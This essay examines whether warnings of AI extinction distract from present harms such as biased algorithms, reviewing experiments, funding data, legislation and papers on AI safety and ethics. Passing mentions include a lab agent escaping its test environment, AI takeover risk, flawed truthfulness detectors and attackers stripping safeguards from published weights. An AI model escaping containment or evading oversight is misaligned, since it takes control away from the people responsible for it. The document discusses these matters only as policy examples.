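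The Year 2000 computer repairs had an advantage over AI policy, because everyone knew when the failures were due and could check afterwards whether they had happened. Superintelligence has no such date. If it seems to be getting further away, a national programme can always find another purpose, such as beating China, curing cancer or protecting the jobs it has created. A legislature could instead set an expiry date, after which the programme would end unless somebody made a new case for it.

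Expiry dates can become a formality, however. Under a 1976 law, an American national emergency lapses after a year unless the president renews it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, while militants were holding American diplomats hostage in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but presidents were still renewing the emergency more than forty years later.

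## Whether warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms

Warnings of catastrophe compete for attention with problems that are already hurting people. In the 2010s, the Dutch tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud, partly because a risk-scoring algorithm treated foreign nationality as a risk factor. Many families fell deep into debt, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Critics of AI alarm fear that discussion of superintelligence will draw attention away from preventing similar cases, an objection philosophers call the distraction argument.

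The argument that warnings of catastrophe crowd out present harms has four premises: attention and money are limited, the warnings take a share of them, that share would otherwise go to present harms, and those harms deserve it more. The second premise is easy to show, but the third is harder. Suppose a newspaper runs ten articles a month about AI, all on present harms. After an open letter about extinction, it runs 25 a month, 12 on extinction and 13 on present harms. Present harms now get 52% of the coverage instead of all of it, but three more articles than before. The warnings have crowded them out only if the newspaper would have run more than 13 articles on present harms without the letter.

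Warnings of catastrophe could reduce the public concern, political time or funding that present harms receive, and evidence about one of these doesn't settle the others. People can become more worried about both at once. A parliamentary hearing on superintelligence takes time that the committee could have used for present harms, though it might add another hearing. A foundation that funds work on catastrophic risk can't give the same money to work on present harms, but it might otherwise have given that money to a museum.

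### The critics' case

The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence statement on extinction on 30 May 2023. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) replied the same day that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. It argued that if the signatories thought existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres and hand everything over to governments. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan suspected that most signatories expected runaway AI only after a scientific advance that nobody could foresee. In that case, they argued, harms that people can already reduce should come first. They also asked why anyone would trust society to manage future AI if it won't do the hard work of managing today's.

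This reply depends on catastrophe being a long way off. Many who now warn of it expect it within years, and some have met the other half of the challenge by calling for a ban or an immediate halt to training. A critic can answer that their forecasts are wrong, but the dispute is then about forecasts rather than distraction.

In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI* (2025), Loi, Müller and Spielkamp set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin and Zurich that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but think that superintelligence gets "outsized attention". They accept that work on accountability and work on long-term safety could in theory help each other. But they think this fails when longtermists multiply a small chance of extinction by a practically unlimited number of future people, because no present harm can match the result. They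 write that "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that human rights abuses could weaken democracies until countries can no longer cooperate against any threat, and that longtermists neglect this route to collapse because it is hard to model.

The objection applies to that calculation, but not to those who fear extinction for the sake of people already alive, as some defenders of 80,000 Hours did.

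Loi and his co-authors cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) has spent on AI safety as evidence that resources have shifted. But the same funder also pays for malaria prevention and farm animal welfare, so the money might otherwise have gone to those causes rather than to work on biased algorithms. Loi and his co-authors also note that the funder's fellowship programme placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI. That work included nine "Insight Forums" in 2023, of which only one was mainly about alignment and "doomsday scenarios". Others covered jobs, elections, privacy and copyright.

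Loi and colleagues also argue that extinction is a convenient worry for AI companies because it never threatens their profits. They reason that either the AI stays under control, or everyone dies and profits no longer matter. OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra counts against this, though the company was reacting to faults it had already seen, not to a distant danger.

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) formally set out the argument that talk of extinction distracts from present harms, and judged it largely unsupported. They list four ways it might do so. It might increase hype and investment, let technology executives dominate policy debates while asking to regulate themselves, help companies steer public discussion towards the future, or lead politicians to legislate for systems that don't exist yet. For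 each, they ask whether it is happening, whether talk of extinction caused it, and whether it would take anything away from efforts to address present harms. Investment in generative AI, for instance, grew almost eightfold in a year to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation. On legislation, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed the one on catastrophic risk.

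Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so he has a stake in the answer. The examples also don't fully support the verdict. They show that politicians still act on present harms, but not that they act as much as they would have without the warnings of catastrophe. Californian legislators spent months on the bill that Newsom vetoed, and nobody knows what else they would have done with that time.

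### What frightening headlines do to public concern

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments, with 10,800 people in total, on how warnings of AI catastrophe affect public opinion. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they couldn't choose them to fit the results. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

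Three groups of participants each read five news headlines with a few lines of text, on AI's existential threats, its immediate harms, or its benefits. A control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

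The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings. The p-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted it upwards because running many tests makes flukes more likely.

| Rating | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
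| | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

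The headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but did not consistently lower their concern about immediate harms. The only result that supports the distraction argument is the fall of 0.42 points in May, which narrowly missed statistical significance at the usual 0.05 level and did not recur in June. The unadjusted June figures imply a 95% range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4, so if there was a real fall, it was probably small. The May and June results aren't fully comparable, because participants in May rated one statement of each kind and those in June rated all of them.

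Participants could also rate both dangers nine out of ten without having to choose between them, as an editor or a minister must. People can pay less attention to a problem without worrying about it less, as Matthew Sisco and colleagues (2023) found for climate change when COVID-19 took over the news. The experiments also measured people's reactions straight after they read five headlines, whereas the distraction argument concerns years of coverage. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says only that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present problems, which is a more careful claim than the title of her article makes.

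Arvind Narayanan, who helped write the May 2023 reply, welcomed the experiments and admitted he had been wrong about distraction. He had changed his mind more than a year earlier. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, quotes him distinguishing individual opinions, which the experiments measured, from the coalitions that lobby for policies. He thinks the distraction argument has failed for both. In his view, safety and ethics campaigners have often benefited from each other's efforts since 2023, even though they are generally unwilling to work together.

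### Where the money and political time went

Google searches measure attention better than opinion surveys do. After the warnings of spring 2023, people searched for prominent critics of AI's present harms and those critics' organisations about as often as before, or more often. In data from January 2022 onwards, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 in searches about copyright and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. For most other topics, the association was indistinguishable from zero. These figures allow for growing interest in AI generally, but another factor could still have affected several kinds of search at once.

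Funding for work on present harms also grew in 2023. In 2021, the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years. In August 2023, it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, nearly four times as much per year. In November, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for such work, without saying over what period. Foundations take months to approve a grant, though, so Ford may have decided on the August grant before the alarm began.

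President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023, covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs as well as catastrophic risks. Britain's AI Safety Summit a few days later focused much more on catastrophe, the subject of three of its four discussions of risk. Its organisers explained that countries could deal with bias and misinformation at home or in existing international forums. A House of Lords report said that exaggerated fears for human existence must not distract policymakers from more immediate problems, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

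In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not focus on bias. This is weak evidence of crowding out, because the institute also set up a team to study present harms, including crimes such as making images of child abuse with AI. A month earlier, President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order on AI, including the parts on bias and the parts on dangerous models. A change of government can therefore set back work on present harms and work on catastrophic risks far more than either sets back the other.

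Publication counts show little sign that either AI safety or AI ethics research is replacing the other. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted 2,874 papers on safety, 2,959 on ethics and 609 that mixed the two at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers from the same field. They left out preprints, which safety researchers use heavily, so they may have undercounted safety work.

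Nobody seems to have tested the effect on legislators or funders directly. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats the effects on institutional agendas, funding and regulatory attention as open questions. Most of the evidence comes from 2023 and 2024, before the leaders of the largest companies called for a slowdown. Researchers could count the hearings, bills and budget lines devoted to each kind of harm before and after the alarm of autumn 2026, then compare the changes with those in countries where the alarm got less coverage.

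An experiment could give legislative aides one of two briefings, on extinction or on biased algorithms, and ask them to divide ten days of hearings among AI and other subjects. Unlike the Zurich participants, the aides would have to give one subject less time in order to give another more. Researchers have run experiments on politicians before. In 2012, Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler sent letters about fact-checking to randomly chosen legislators in nine American states, then checked how accurate the legislators' public statements were.

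### The reverse complaint

Some people who fear catastrophe think attention to present harms is the distraction. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* argues that campaigns about AI ethics have made "safety" an unwelcome word in the Trump administration, so officials who might take the risk of extinction seriously are reluctant to listen. A reader of the post added that someone who thinks the real problem is racist AI may be content with a superintelligence that isn't racist. The reader also thought halting development would help with many present harms, whereas fixing those harms one at a time would not prevent an AI takeover.

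Some campaigners for a halt avoid mentioning present harms because they find that audiences already tend to picture superintelligence as a better chatbot rather than a system that could outmanoeuvre governments. They find that examples from today's products reinforce this impression.

There is even less evidence that attention to present harms crowds out concern about catastrophe than there is for the reverse. The Zurich experiments included a group that read only headlines about immediate harms, so their data could be used to test whether such headlines make people less worried about extinction. Hoes and Gilardi have made the data public, but their article concentrates on whether warnings of extinction reduce concern about immediate harms.

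About 95% of the 3,555 AI ethics and AI safety papers examined in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) did not engage substantively with the other field. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to classify the papers and checked 272 of its judgements themselves. Outright rejection of the other field was rare, but more common among ethics papers (1.48%) than safety papers (0.34%).

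### Assessing a risk and the politics of risk

Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, suggest that the two sides are often answering different questions. Assessing a risk means estimating its likelihood and potential harm, then deciding whether to tolerate it, reduce it, pass it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. Companies routinely do this for dangers on very different timescales. A chemical company can prevent spills this year while planning for a future in which it must burn less carbon. Sætra and Danaher think governments could treat AI the same way, with effort in proportion to each risk.

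The politics of risk concerns who gains when people discuss a danger. Two officials might agree that there is a 2% chance of AI takeover by 2035 and still disagree about whether their minister should give a speech on it, because one of them expects the speech to help AI companies write their own rules. Evidence about who drafted earlier rules might settle that disagreement, but a better forecast of the risk would not.

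Sætra and Danaher admit that their method won't persuade everyone. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn of extinction are "not natural allies" of those working on present harms, and she probably wouldn't want to assess risks with them. The method also doesn't settle the hardest estimate, how likely a catastrophe is, so two people could follow it and still recommend very different budgets. Sætra and Danaher's illustrative matrix puts runaway AI in the low-likelihood column, but Evan Hubinger, who gives AI more than a 10% chance of killing everyone within ten years, would not put it there.

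### Shared safeguards and real choices

Much of the work of managing AI is useful whichever danger takes priority. An auditor with access to a company's data, models and staff can look for both discrimination and sabotage. An incident-reporting office can take reports from a hospital whose software overlooks sick patients and from a laboratory whose agent has escaped its test environment. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that ethics and safety researchers both distrust current tests. Ethics researchers complain that many benchmarks don't define what they measure, and safety researchers have found that tools meant to detect whether a model is being truthful may detect only whether a sentence contains a negative.

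These measures address both present harms and catastrophic risks only if the rules cover both. California's 2025 law on frontier AI requires large developers to report incidents such as a loss of control that injures someone, but not a model that rejects qualified women for jobs. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines serious incidents more broadly, to include breaches of fundamental rights. A shared office would also need some staff who understand benefits law and others who understand network security, so combining the work saves less than it might seem to.

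Some critics think audits themselves could be a distraction. Tech Policy Press' *The Siren Song of AI Safety* compares them to criminal justice reforms that made searches and arrests fairer without questioning the system of punishment. Activists who oppose the way AI companies take people's data and labour might likewise end up arguing about how well an audit was done. This is a reason to let regulators forbid uses of AI as well as inspect them.

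Other cases require a real choice, as when a regulator with ten inspectors has to decide where to send them. Removing biased and abusive text from training data may reduce discrimination, but Swoboda and colleagues accept that someone who mainly fears an AI takeover might consider it ineffective. Safeguards can also conflict, since some methods of reducing toxic language have made models more biased against marginalised groups.

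The choice is hardest when a company decides whether to publish a model's weights, the numbers needed to run it independently. Publishing them would protect a clinic in Nairobi from a supplier that raises its prices or shuts down. But it would also let an attacker remove the model's safeguards, and the company could never recall the weights.
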